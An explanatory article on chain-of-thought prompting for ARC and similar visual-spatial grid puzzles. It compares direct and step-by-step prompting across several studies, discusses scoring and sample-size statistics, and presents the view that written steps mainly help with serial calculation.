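# Chain-of-thought prompting on ARC and other visual-spatial puzzles

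## Grid puzzles, prompts and scoring

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question. It became popular in 2022, when researchers at Google found that it more than doubled the scores of the largest models then available on arithmetic word problems. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. He designed it to measure how well a person or a machine handles unfamiliar problems, and language models did badly on it for about five years.

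Since 2023, researchers have tested chain-of-thought prompting on ARC and similar visual-spatial puzzles, with conflicting results. In some experiments, written steps lowered the score or left it unchanged, while in others the score roughly doubled. Much of the argument depends on small procedural details, such as what text the model received and how many answers it could submit.

### One task, as a picture and as text

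An ARC task consists of a few demonstration pairs of grids and a test input grid. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule from the demonstrations and build the output grid for the test input.

One of the smallest tasks uses grids of three rows and three columns, and its rule is to move the coloured shape down by one row. Galanti and Baron (2024), in *Intelligence Analysis of Language Models*, gave this task to four open-weight language models. The test input holds a bar two cells tall in the top left corner, and in the correct output the bar sits one row lower:

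```
input      output
■ · ·      · · ·
■ · ·      ■ · ·
· · ·      ■ · ·
```

A person solving the task sees something like this picture, in colour. A language model usually receives text. Galanti and Baron wrote each colour as a digit, put spaces between the digits and marked the end of each row with a line break, so that the test input became this string, in which `\n` stands for the line break:

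```
2 0 0\n2 0 0\n0 0 0
```

The correct answer is `0 0 0\n2 0 0\n2 0 0`. The digits are only labels. ARC viewers usually paint 0 black and 2 red, but any other colours would do, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* points out. (ARC Prize is the nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, and it now runs the benchmark.) There are also other encodings, or ways of turning a grid into text. In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried digits with nothing between them, digits separated by vertical bars, and colour words in place of digits. In all of these encodings, the two cells of the red bar, which touch in the picture, are separated by two black cells and a line break. Researchers disagree about how much this separation hurts a model's performance.

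The test input alone does not determine the rule. Moving the bar down one row gives the correct output, but so does letting it fall to the floor of the grid or turning the whole grid upside down. A solver can distinguish these rules only by using the demonstrations. For instance, a demonstration in which a horizontal bar moves from the top row to the middle row would rule out the fall and the flip, since both would put the bar in the bottom row. Solving a task therefore requires both finding the rule and applying it correctly to a new grid, and a solver can do one but fail at the other.

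### What ARC assumes a solver knows

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced ARC, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it does not know. On that definition, a high score is poor evidence of intelligence if the developer could reach it with unlimited practice data. So each ARC task has its own rule, and Chollet designed the tasks by hand because developers could reverse-engineer a program that generated them. The corpus has 1,000 tasks, of which Chollet published 800 and kept 200 private. Grids range from a single cell to 30 rows by 30 columns, with a median height of nine and a median width of ten, and each cell has one of ten colours. A task has 3.3 demonstrations on average and nearly always one test input.

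Comparing solvers fairly also requires some agreement about what they already know. Chollet drew on the developmental psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, who proposed that people have a small stock of "core knowledge", innate or learned very early, on which later learning builds. Chollet designed ARC for solvers that already have four parts of this knowledge.

The first is objects. A solver should group cells that touch or share a colour into one object, expect that object to persist when noise or another shape covers part of it, and understand that objects can affect each other on contact. The second is goals. Many pairs of grids look like the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line that turns at obstacles until it reaches a target. Chollet thought this part useful but perhaps not strictly necessary. The third is counting and comparing quantities below about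 ten. The last is simple geometry, including lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, copying, and being inside or outside a boundary. The moving bar needs only the idea that two touching cells make one object and some notion of "down". No ARC task requires language or facts about the world.

Chollet acknowledged in the same paper that it is uncertain how well the puzzles match this list. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), by Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell, adds that even recognising an object in an ARC grid can depend on context, so the knowledge a solver needs is much more open-ended than a list of four headings suggests. The puzzles are not trivial for people either. Chollet checked that at least one of three testers with high IQs could solve each task. A later study, cited in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*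 (2025) by Beger, Yi and colleagues, put average human accuracy at 64% on the public evaluation tasks.

### Exact match, pass@1 and pass@2

A solver gets credit for a task only if its output grid has the right size and every cell is correct, for every test input. Some teams also track the share of correct cells, which ARC Prize's guide calls pixel correctness, but this figure can overstate a solver's performance. In the moving bar example, copying the test input unchanged gets seven of the nine cells right, or 78%, and scores zero under exact match.

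Because every cell must be correct, small error rates matter more on larger grids. Suppose a model knows the rule and writes each cell correctly with probability 0.999, with independent errors. It will get a 3×3 grid entirely right 99% of the time, a 9×10 grid 91% of the time, and a 900-cell 30×30 grid only 41% of the time. A wrong answer on a large grid is therefore weak evidence that the model missed the rule. A right answer is very unlikely to be luck, since even a 3×3 grid can be filled with ten colours in a billion ways. But it is weaker evidence that the model found the intended rule, because a model that flips the grid upside down also passes the moving-bar puzzle.

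Results also depend on how many answers a solver may submit. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved with one answer per task. Pass@2 is the share solved when the solver may give two answers and only one must be correct. Chollet's original rules allowed three attempts at each test input. ARC Prize allows two, for both people and machines (ARC Prize, 2025). Beger and colleagues report pass@1 to save money. Galanti and Baron ran every task three times and counted it as solved if any run succeeded, which amounts to pass@3. They then kept the best result from three encodings.

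These choices can change a score substantially. For example, a model with a pass@1 of 30% might make two independent attempts at each task. Its pass@2 is still 30% if it always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the rest, but it rises to 1 − (1 − 0.3)², or 51%, if the model has a 30% chance on every task. A ten-point gap between two papers may therefore come only from how they count attempts, so comparisons are safest within a single paper that treats both prompts the same way.

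### Related puzzle sets

ARC is now called ARC-AGI-1. The best models solve nearly all of it, and ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 list several at 98.5%. Studies of written reasoning steps also use six related puzzle sets.

- ConceptARC has 480 puzzles in the ARC format, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", and its makers meant them to be easy for people.
- 1D-ARC, which Xu and colleagues built, adapts ARC's kinds of transformation to grids with a single row, so that each object stays in one piece when the grid becomes text.
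- MiniARC, by Subin Kim and colleagues (2022), keeps every grid to five rows and five columns.
- RAVEN, which Chi Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, imitates Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test from the 1930s. The solver sees a 3×3 arrangement of figures with the last one missing and picks the missing figure from eight options, so guessing alone scores about 12.5%.
- ARC-AGI-2, which Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe, has the same format as ARC but harder tasks, many of which combine several interacting rules or apply one rule in a sequence where each step depends on the last.
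- ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed grids with turn-based interactive environments. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the solver gets no instructions and no stated goal and has to discover both by acting.

### Direct answers and written steps

The simplest way to give a model an ARC task is direct answering, in which the prompt contains the demonstrations and the test input, and the model replies with only the output grid. For the moving bar, the whole reply would be three rows of digits. With written steps, the model might first write that every shape in the demonstrations moves down one row, that the bar fills rows one and two of the first column, and that it must end up in rows two and three, before giving the grid.

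*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method of getting such steps, which puts eight solved problems into the prompt before the new one. Ordinarily, each solved problem gives only a question and its answer. For example, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the answer is 11. Wei and colleagues added the working in between, that two cans of three make six balls and that five and six make 11. The model then followed the pattern and wrote out working for the new problem. A solved problem like this, separate from the question being asked, is called a worked example.

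Two of their control experiments help to show what the method requires. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed, so that it produced extra text without any content. In the other, it gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Both scored about the same as direct answering, so the steps had to have content and come before the answer. Even then, small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with direct answers, and on problems that took a single operation the gain was tiny or negative.

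Later the same year, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that a model can produce reasoning steps without a worked example. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then sent the text back with a request for the final answer. They tested one GPT-3 model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With neither examples nor steps, it solved 10.4% of the problems. It solved 15.6% with eight examples without steps, 40.7% with only the instruction to think step by step, and 48.7% with eight worked examples that included steps. On arithmetic, most of the improvement came from writing steps, and the examples added a little. Later models solve nearly all of GSM8K, but these early results are the reason people expected so much when they turned to ARC.

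Much of this prompting is unnecessary with a reasoning model. Its developer has trained it, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed), to write long steps before every answer, whether or not the prompt mentions them. Users can set the reasoning effort, which limits how much the model may write before answering. Beger and colleagues gave two such models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning budget of 16,000 tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* separates reasoning models, which it plots at several levels of effort, from base models, which answer without extended reasoning. Comparing effort levels tests the effect of writing more or fewer steps, so it doesn't show how a model would perform with none.

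### "Zero-shot" and "few-shot"

Machine-learning researchers call a prompt "few-shot" if it includes some solved examples and "zero-shot" if it includes none. These terms are clear for word problems but ambiguous for ARC, because every ARC task includes solved examples, called demonstrations. Galanti and Baron do not count the demonstrations, so they call a prompt containing only the task zero-shot, while Xu and colleagues count them and call essentially the same prompt few-shot. Neither usage matches that of Kojima and colleagues, whose zero-shot prompts contain no solved examples at all.

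| Source | Name of the prompt | Demonstrations inside the problem | Other solved problems in the prompt | Prompt calls for steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galanti and Baron | zero-shot | yes | none | no |
| Xu and colleagues | few-shot | yes | none | no |
| Galanti and Baron | chain-of-thought | yes | one, with steps | yes |
| Xu and colleagues | in-context few-shot with CoT | yes | two, with steps | yes |
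| Kojima and colleagues | zero-shot | no | none | no |
| Kojima and colleagues | zero-shot-CoT | no | none | yes |
| Wei and colleagues | standard prompting | no | eight, answers only | no |
| Wei and colleagues | chain-of-thought prompting | no | eight, with steps | yes |

The last two columns matter more than the names. A demonstration gives information about the rule of the puzzle being solved, while a worked example comes from a different puzzle with a different rule and can only show the model how to approach solving one.

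ARC Prize's testing policy describes models on the first two versions of ARC as direct input-to-output predictors, meaning that they have no tools, such as the ability to run code, and no surrounding software to help them. This differs from direct answering, because a reasoning model may still write thousands of words before its grid.

The table also shows a weakness in the two ARC experiments. Wei and colleagues compared prompts that contained the same eight problems and differed only in whether they included the steps. The chain-of-thought prompts of Xu and colleagues and of Galanti and Baron add both steps and extra puzzles. Neither comparison includes a prompt with an extra puzzle and its answer but no working, so a change in score could come from either addition. Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 sometimes gave an output grid with no reasoning, even when the prompt contained two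 worked examples.

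## Direct answers and written steps compared on ARC

Researchers have measured what written steps add by giving a model the same ARC tasks twice, once asking for a direct answer and once for steps. Xu and colleagues did this in 2023 and Galanti and Baron in 2024. Moghe and Chin (2026) repeated the comparison in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, using a newer model, DeepSeek V3.2, and eight times as many tasks. Written steps made no overall difference to the weaker models, helped GPT-4 a little and almost doubled DeepSeek V3.2's score. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two earlier experiments used only 50 tasks, too few to detect even a large effect reliably, and "chain-of-thought" meant something different in each study.

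### Two experiments on the same 50 tasks

Xu and colleagues chose their 50 tasks because an existing program, ARGA, could already solve them. ARGA searches through combinations of 15 hand-written grid operations, so they expected these tasks to be among the easiest in ARC and the scores to be an upper limit for GPT. When GPT-4 received the grids themselves as text, it did only slightly better on these tasks than on the full public training set, solving 26% of the 50 and 20% of all 400 with the best encoding.

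Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with four encodings of the puzzles. They set the temperature to 0, so the models always picked the most likely next token. Their chain-of-thought prompt differed from the direct one only in its two worked examples, which were simple ARC-like puzzles. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 50.

| Encoding | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, worked examples | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, worked examples |
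|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, nothing between them | 3 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Digits, vertical bars | 4 | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| Colour words, commas | 3 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Colour words, vertical bars | 4 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| Total out of 200 | 14 | 14 | 36 | 47 |

GPT-3.5 solved 14 of 200 whether it answered directly or wrote out steps. With written steps, GPT-4 rose from 36 to 47 (18% to 23.5%) and improved under every encoding. But the encoding mattered at least as much as the prompt. With no worked examples, GPT-4 went from 5 tasks to 12 when colour words and commas replaced bare digits. GPT-4's best chain-of-thought score was one task higher than its best direct score, while the gain was five in the bottom row of encodings. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of the objects in each grid instead of the grid itself, chain-of-thought prompting no longer helped (74 of 200 directly, 71 with worked examples).

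It is also unclear how often GPT-4 wrote steps. Xu and colleagues published its reasoning for the 13 tasks it solved with colour words, vertical bars and worked examples. GPT-4 wrote no steps for seven of them, and for the other six it wrote a few short lines stating the rule, for instance that the coloured objects move down one row. The rise from 36 to 47 is therefore the effect of putting two solved puzzles in the prompt, which led GPT-4 to write steps only some of the time.

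Galanti and Baron took over the same 50 tasks and tested four open-weight models: Code Llama in two sizes (7 and 13 billion parameters), Phind, which is a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama with further training, and Mixtral 8x7B. Their chain-of-thought prompt contained one worked example, a fixed task from the dataset with reasoning that they had tailored to it, and they left that task out of the test. No model solved more than two tasks under either prompt, and only four of the 50 tasks fell to any model at all. Their results, rearranged by task number, look like this:

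| Model | Solved directly | Solved with worked example | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 3, 14 | 3 | none | 14 |
| Code Llama 13B | 3 | 3, 14 | 14 | none |
| Phind | 3, 14 | 14, 47 | 47 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3, 14 | 3, 17 | 17 | 14 |

The direct and chain-of-thought prompts each produced seven successes in 200. Adding the worked example gained three successes and lost three others. Task 3, the moving bar, accounts for half of all the successes. Galanti and Baron called the value of chain-of-thought questionable and noted that the smaller Code Llama did better without it while the larger one did better with it. That difference is due to task 14, which the smaller model solved only without chain-of-thought and the larger model solved only with it.

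Their scoring was also generous, since it allowed three tries per task and counted only the best of three encodings. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving any task on any try would solve an average of 0.25 tasks in a single pass over 50. With three tries under each of three encodings, and only the best encoding counted, its expected score would rise to about 1.5 tasks. The actual successes clustered on a few tasks, so the chance of success was not the same for every task. Still, scores of one or two could come from models that almost never solve an ARC task.

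### What 50 tasks can show

The top score in Galanti and Baron's experiment was 2 tasks out of 50, or 4%, but the model's true success rate on similar tasks could be far from that. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. At a true rate of 0.5%, the model would solve two or more of 50 tasks in only about one in 40 experiments, and at 14% it would solve two or fewer about as rarely. Two prompts that both score 2 out of 50 could easily have true rates that differ by a factor of several.

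A task-by-task comparison is more sensitive because the model attempts the same puzzles under both prompts. A task that it solves under both prompts, or under neither, doesn't help to decide which prompt is better, so the exact McNemar test uses only the tasks that the model gains or loses when the prompt changes. If the prompts were equally good, each of these changes would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. Five changes in the same direction would then have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.06, and six would have a probability of 0.03. The smallest result that shows a difference at the conventional 5% threshold is therefore six changed tasks, all in the same direction.

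Across Galanti and Baron's models, six task results changed between direct answers and written steps, three for the better and three for the worse. Six changes are too few to rule out an effect. The true share of gains could lie anywhere from 12% to 88%, so losses could outnumber gains by about seven to one, or the reverse. Even this range overstates the evidence, because the six changes come from four related models on the same four tasks.

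The test can only give bounds for Xu and colleagues' results, because they did not list which tasks GPT-4 solved with the direct prompt. The largest gain under any one encoding was five tasks. Even if GPT-4 lost none, the probability is 0.06, so no single row of their table passes the threshold. The net gain of 11 across all four encodings might pass. The probability is 0.001 if GPT-4 gained 11 tasks and lost none, but 0.06 if it gained 20 and lost nine. Both figures treat the 200 results as independent, though they come from the same 50 tasks under four encodings. The worked examples probably helped GPT-4 a little.

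Small samples are also a problem in newer work. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, compared GPT-4o with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on 50 ARC tasks. GPT-4o solved eight and o1-preview solved nine. The researchers concluded that o1-preview was barely better and, because it was also slow and subject to a quota, left it out of their other experiments. With nine successes in 50, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%, so the result could not rule out a sizeable advantage. Later reasoning models solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-1.

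Repeating the same tasks also does little to reduce the uncertainty. Lee, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave a version of GPT-4 the same 100 evaluation tasks five times with a chain-of-thought prompt. It solved 11 tasks in one run and 10 in each of the other four. The result is very stable for those 100 tasks, but the confidence interval for its solve rate on similar tasks still runs from about 5% to 18%. Testing more tasks would narrow that interval.

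### One added field and 400 tasks

Moghe and Chin mainly studied two multi-stage systems, which scored higher than any single prompt. The simple baselines they used for comparison make up the cleanest of the three tests. For these, they ran DeepSeek V3.2 on all 400 tasks in ARC's public evaluation set, with its thinking mode off and at temperature 0. Each grid went into the prompt as text with row and column numbers along its edges.

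In the direct condition, the model had to reply in JSON, a text format made up of named fields, with a single field for the output grid, so it had nowhere to write any steps. In the chain-of-thought condition, the reply had a "reasoning" field before the output field, and the prompt included an extra instruction to use it. Everything else stayed the same. Neither prompt included a worked example, so this experiment avoids the main weakness of the other two, which added the steps and the extra puzzles at the same time.

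With one answer allowed per task, the model solved 62 tasks (15.50%) with the direct prompt and 120 (30.00%) with the reasoning field. The gain was 14.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9.75 to 19.25. Moghe and Chin computed the interval by drawing 10,000 samples of 400 tasks from their results, keeping each task's two outcomes together.

They did not break the gain down into tasks gained and tasks lost, but the width of the interval makes an estimate possible. Let *g* be the share of tasks gained and *l* the share lost, so that *g* − *l* = 0.145. Over *n* tasks, the standard error of that difference is

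√((*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²) / *n*).

An interval 9.5 points wide implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. With *n* = 400, this gives *g* + *l* ≈ 0.26, or roughly 80 tasks gained and 22 lost. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in fewer than one in a million experiments.

The same estimate suggests that DeepSeek, when given the reasoning field, failed about a third of the tasks it had solved directly. Some of these failures may be due to variation between runs. Moghe and Chin ran each prompt once and, from informal comparisons, estimated the noise in a single run's score at about two points either way. That is small compared with a gain of 14.5 points, but it could explain many of the individual tasks whose results changed.

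Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from another Chinese developer, also solved more tasks with the reasoning field, 28 of 99 compared with 17 when answering directly. DeepSeek went from 15 to 32 on the same tasks. Qwen's gain is weaker evidence on its own. If its results changed as often as DeepSeek's did, on about one task in four, then it gained about 18 tasks and lost seven. A split that uneven has a probability of 0.04 under the coin-toss assumption.

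The evaluation tasks have been public since 2019, so either model's training data may have included them or discussions of them. Moghe and Chin argue that any such advantage is the same for every condition, so the differences between conditions can still be interpreted. This is reasonable, but it assumes that memorization helps both prompts equally. A model trained on verbal descriptions of the solutions might use them more easily when it can write out its steps.

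### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in nearly every respect that could matter, as the table shows.

| | Xu and colleagues | Galanti and Baron | Moghe and Chin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | four open-weight models | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Tasks | 50 that ARGA could solve | the same 50 | 400 evaluation tasks |
| What the chain-of-thought prompt added | two worked examples | one worked example | a reasoning field and an instruction to use it |
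| Could the model skip the steps? | yes, and GPT-4 often did | yes | the reply format called for them |
| Scoring | each encoding separately | best of three encodings, three tries | one answer |
| Solved directly | 14 and 36 of 200 | 7 of 200 | 62 of 400 |
| Solved with the chain-of-thought prompt | 14 and 47 of 200 | 7 of 200 | 120 of 400 |

Sample size alone could explain the difference between Galanti and Baron's result and Moghe and Chin's. About 78% of DeepSeek's changed tasks were gains, which is within the 12% to 88% range consistent with Galanti and Baron's data. Their models also solved so few tasks that even a large relative improvement would have been hard to detect. If the worked example had doubled a typical model's success rate, the model would have gone from two tasks to four, a change too small to pass the test. Their experiment is therefore poor evidence that written steps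 don't help on ARC, though it is good evidence that one worked example did not raise these particular models' scores far above zero.

Sample size explains less of the gap between GPT-4 and DeepSeek. If GPT-4 had gained and lost tasks at DeepSeek's estimated rates, 50 tasks would have produced about ten gains and three losses, a net gain of seven. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 9% of the time, so the experiment could have missed an effect of this size. But GPT-4's net gains under the four encodings were four, one, one and five, all below seven, which suggests that its true gain was smaller.

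The most likely reason is how much each model wrote. GPT-4 wrote at most a short statement of a rule, while DeepSeek apparently wrote much more. Moghe and Chin report that a direct answer cost about $0.002 per task and an answer with reasoning about $0.004, and at the prices they list the difference pays for a few thousand extra tokens. That is enough for a model to test a rule against every demonstration and then work out the output row by row, while two lines only leave room to state the rule. A fair comparison of GPT-4 and DeepSeek would need to match the length of the steps, and neither experiment did.

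Skipped steps would also have reduced GPT-4's measured gain. If GPT-4 left out the steps in half its replies, and those replies did as well as direct answers, the measured gain of 5.5 points would reflect a gain of 11 points in the replies with steps, which is not far from DeepSeek's 14.5. This calculation is only an illustration. GPT-4 probably skipped steps more often on some kinds of task than on others, and Xu and colleagues published its reasoning only for the tasks it solved.

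The opposite kind of dilution happens when a model reasons in writing although the researcher wanted a direct answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons, on tasks other than ARC, did nothing to prevent this. They then measured its effect on mathematics, logic and language questions by comparing "requested" direct answers, where the prompt asks for the answer alone, with "forced" ones, where they wrote the start of the answer for the model and cut the output off after a few words. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen4-Max, a commercial model with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced answers. The gains differed because 79% of its requested answers were long, and long answers mostly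 contained working.

Moghe and Chin's direct condition resembles a forced answer because the reply had only a field for the grid. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Galanti and Baron describe such a restriction. If GPT-4 sometimes explained the rule before giving its grid in the direct conditions of those studies, the baselines already included part of the benefit of written steps, and the measured gains were too small.

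There is some reason to doubt that this happened often on ARC. Ariel and colleagues also found that putting five solved questions in the prompt, with answers but no working, cut the share of long requested answers on school-level word problems from 43.7% to 4.0%. Every ARC task similarly shows several inputs with bare outputs, which may encourage a model to reply with only an output. GPT-4 also tended to skip steps even after two worked examples, which adds to the doubt. A researcher could settle the matter with little work by counting how many direct replies contained anything besides a grid.

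The models' training may also explain the difference. DeepSeek V3.2 had gone through general reinforcement learning, some of it aimed at reasoning. Moghe and Chin switched off its thinking mode, which removes the separate stage of hidden reasoning but does not undo the training, so the model may have been better than GPT-4 at using a blank field. Across the three experiments, more capable models gained more, from nothing for Code Llama and GPT-3.5 to a little for GPT-4 and a lot for DeepSeek. Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern in arithmetic in 2022. But the experiments differ in so many other ways that this ordering could be a coincidence.

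The choice of tasks and encoding probably matters less. The evaluation tasks seem to be harder than the training tasks. GPT-4 solved 20% of the training set in Xu and colleagues' tests, and a related version of the model solved about 10% of Lee and colleagues' sample of evaluation tasks. Harder tasks might leave more room for written steps to help, or they might be too hard for the model under either prompt. The row and column numbers in Moghe and Chin's grids could also have favoured written steps, since they make it easy to write down where an object is. But both prompts included the numbers, and Moghe and Chin did not test grids without them.

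Scores vary with the kind of step-by-step prompt. Besides chain-of-thought, Lee and colleagues tried two more elaborate methods on their 100 tasks. In "least-to-most" prompting, the model splits the task into smaller ones and solves them in order. In "tree of thoughts", it proposes several candidates at each stage and votes for the best. Over five runs, chain-of-thought averaged 10.2%, least-to-most 5.6% and tree of thoughts 6.2%. Lee and colleagues attributed the lower scores to small early mistakes that grew as later stages built on them. They did not test direct answers, so their results do not establish whether any of the three methods was better than answering without written steps.

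*The Curse of CoT* (2025), which includes 835 ARC items, is the main study that found direct answers did better than written steps. Other recent work on ARC-like puzzles adds little to the comparison. Beger and colleagues added a reasoning field much like Moghe and Chin's when they tested non-reasoning models on ConceptARC, but they don't describe a version of that prompt without the field, so its effect is unknown.

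*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver built around GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 that scored 72.9% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, well above either model alone. During development, Land found that prompts prescribing the stages of reasoning made the candidate solutions more alike and lowered the score. This is one developer's experience, not a controlled test. These models write long reasoning steps whether or not they are asked to, so the result is evidence against prescribing the steps but doesn't show how the models would score with no steps at all.

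## The view that written steps help mainly with calculation

One explanation for these uneven results is that written steps mainly help a language model calculate. On this view, they help when a problem needs a long chain of operations, each using the result of the one before, and add little otherwise. If ARC mostly requires spotting a rule, chain-of-thought prompting should help on only some of its tasks. The claims about how models compute and where gains have appeared so far hold up well, but the claim about what ARC tasks require is only partly right.

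### A fixed number of layers per token

The language models in these experiments are transformers, which produce each token by passing their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many operations at once, such as comparing every cell of a grid with every other cell. But an operation that needs another operation's result has to wait for a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many operations that build on one another fit into one pass. Writing out steps gets around this limit because each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next pass, which can start from the intermediate result instead of working it out again.

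Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of this idea in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They represented a calculation as a circuit of simple gates (AND, OR and NOT), in which the output of one gate can feed another. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute any circuit of *T* gates if it writes about *T* intermediate tokens. In the proof, each token holds the value of one gate, which the model computes by looking up that gate's inputs and combining them. If the same transformer writes no intermediate tokens and stores its numbers with fixed precision, it cannot solve some simple problems for long inputs, such as deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

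The theorem also explains why Wei and colleagues' rows of dots did not help. Dots hold no intermediate values for later passes to use.

The number of steps matters too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that transformers gain little power from a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, but gain more on sequential problems when the number is proportional to the length itself. For an ARC prompt with 1,000 cells, the logarithm is about 10. These results describe how the number of steps grows with input length and ignore constant factors, so they don't predict how many tokens a particular puzzle needs. Still, they are a reason to expect GPT-4's two-line statements of a rule to help less than DeepSeek's few thousand tokens.

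Li, Liu and colleagues tested the idea by training small transformers from scratch. In one problem, the model had to work out the combined effect of a series of shuffles of five items. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from one to five. Models that wrote the running result after each shuffle solved the problem. In another problem, the model had to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 7. A transformer can do much of this work in parallel, unlike the shuffling, so shallow models handled moderately long inputs without written steps, although steps still helped on longer ones.

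Steps might also have helped by giving the models more information during training. To check this, the researchers trained other models to predict the same partial results without letting them read those results back. On the serial problems, these models did much worse than the ones that wrote steps.

The theorem shows that suitable settings of a transformer's weights exist, but not that training will find them. A large model with dozens of layers can also do a fairly long chain of operations without writing anything, so written steps should help only when the chain is too long for the layers to complete.

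### Where the gains appeared

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence that the gains are concentrated in calculation problems. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, for a total of 1,218 comparisons.

| Kind of task | Average gain from chain-of-thought, in points |
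|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic, such as sorting words or finding a shortest path | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logical reasoning | 6.9 |
| All other kinds together | 0.7 |

They then ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. On questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension, models scored about the same with either prompt. Outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning, written steps produced a statistically significant gain in 59 of the 182 pairings of a model with a dataset, but 26 of those came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU Pro.

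Those exams include mathematics, so Sprague and colleagues separated the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU. On the rest, direct answers did almost as well as written steps. The equals sign is a crude marker, since it can appear only because the model calculated in its reply, but the result suggests that the gain on MMLU came mostly from calculation.

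To find out what the written steps were doing, Sprague and colleagues divided the work on mathematics and logic problems into planning (translating the question into a program or a set of logical formulas) and execution (working out the answer from that plan). The model either wrote a plan and answered at once, wrote a plan and worked through it step by step, or handed its plan to a Python interpreter or an automatic theorem prover. A plan alone produced little of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Working through the plan in writing did much better, and the external solver did better still in most settings. They concluded that chain-of-thought prompting is a poor but universal substitute for such a solver.

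Many purely verbal tasks in the study gained almost nothing from written steps, while a spatial one, BIG-bench Navigate, showed a large gain. The results therefore don't support a division between language and vision that puts ARC on the side where steps don't help. In Navigate, the task is to decide whether a list of moves leads back to the starting point, which a solver can do by counting the steps moved. The "ARC-Challenge" among the study's 20 datasets is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles.

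Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it translates naturally into a well-agreed formal system. By that definition, an ARC task is only partly symbolic, because a known rule translates easily into a short program but there is no agreed formal method for working out the rule from three demonstrations.

The study is dated in one respect, since its models wrote out steps because they were prompted to, and today's leading models do so by default. Its main pattern has lasted. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction between symbolic and other tasks, and adds later work in which writing out steps lowered scores. Ariel and colleagues found a median gain of only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and far larger gains on mathematics.

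They also found that models often reason when asked for a bare answer. Roughly 27% to 29% of these answers on the two mathematics benchmarks contained a reasoning step, compared with about 14% on a mixed set of logic and language tasks. Ordinary comparisons therefore probably understate the gains on mathematics more than those on the other tasks. The exact numbers in the table above depend on how each team obtained its direct answers, but the ordering is probably right.

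### Two grids worked by hand

The remaining claim is that ARC tasks mostly require something other than calculation. This is true of only some tasks, as two small grids illustrate. In the first, the rule is to colour the largest grey object red and the other grey objects blue. Black is written as 0, blue as 1, red as 2 and grey as 5.

```
input            output
5 5 0 0 5 0 0    2 2 0 0 1 0 0
5 5 0 0 5 0 5    2 2 0 0 1 0 1
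0 0 0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

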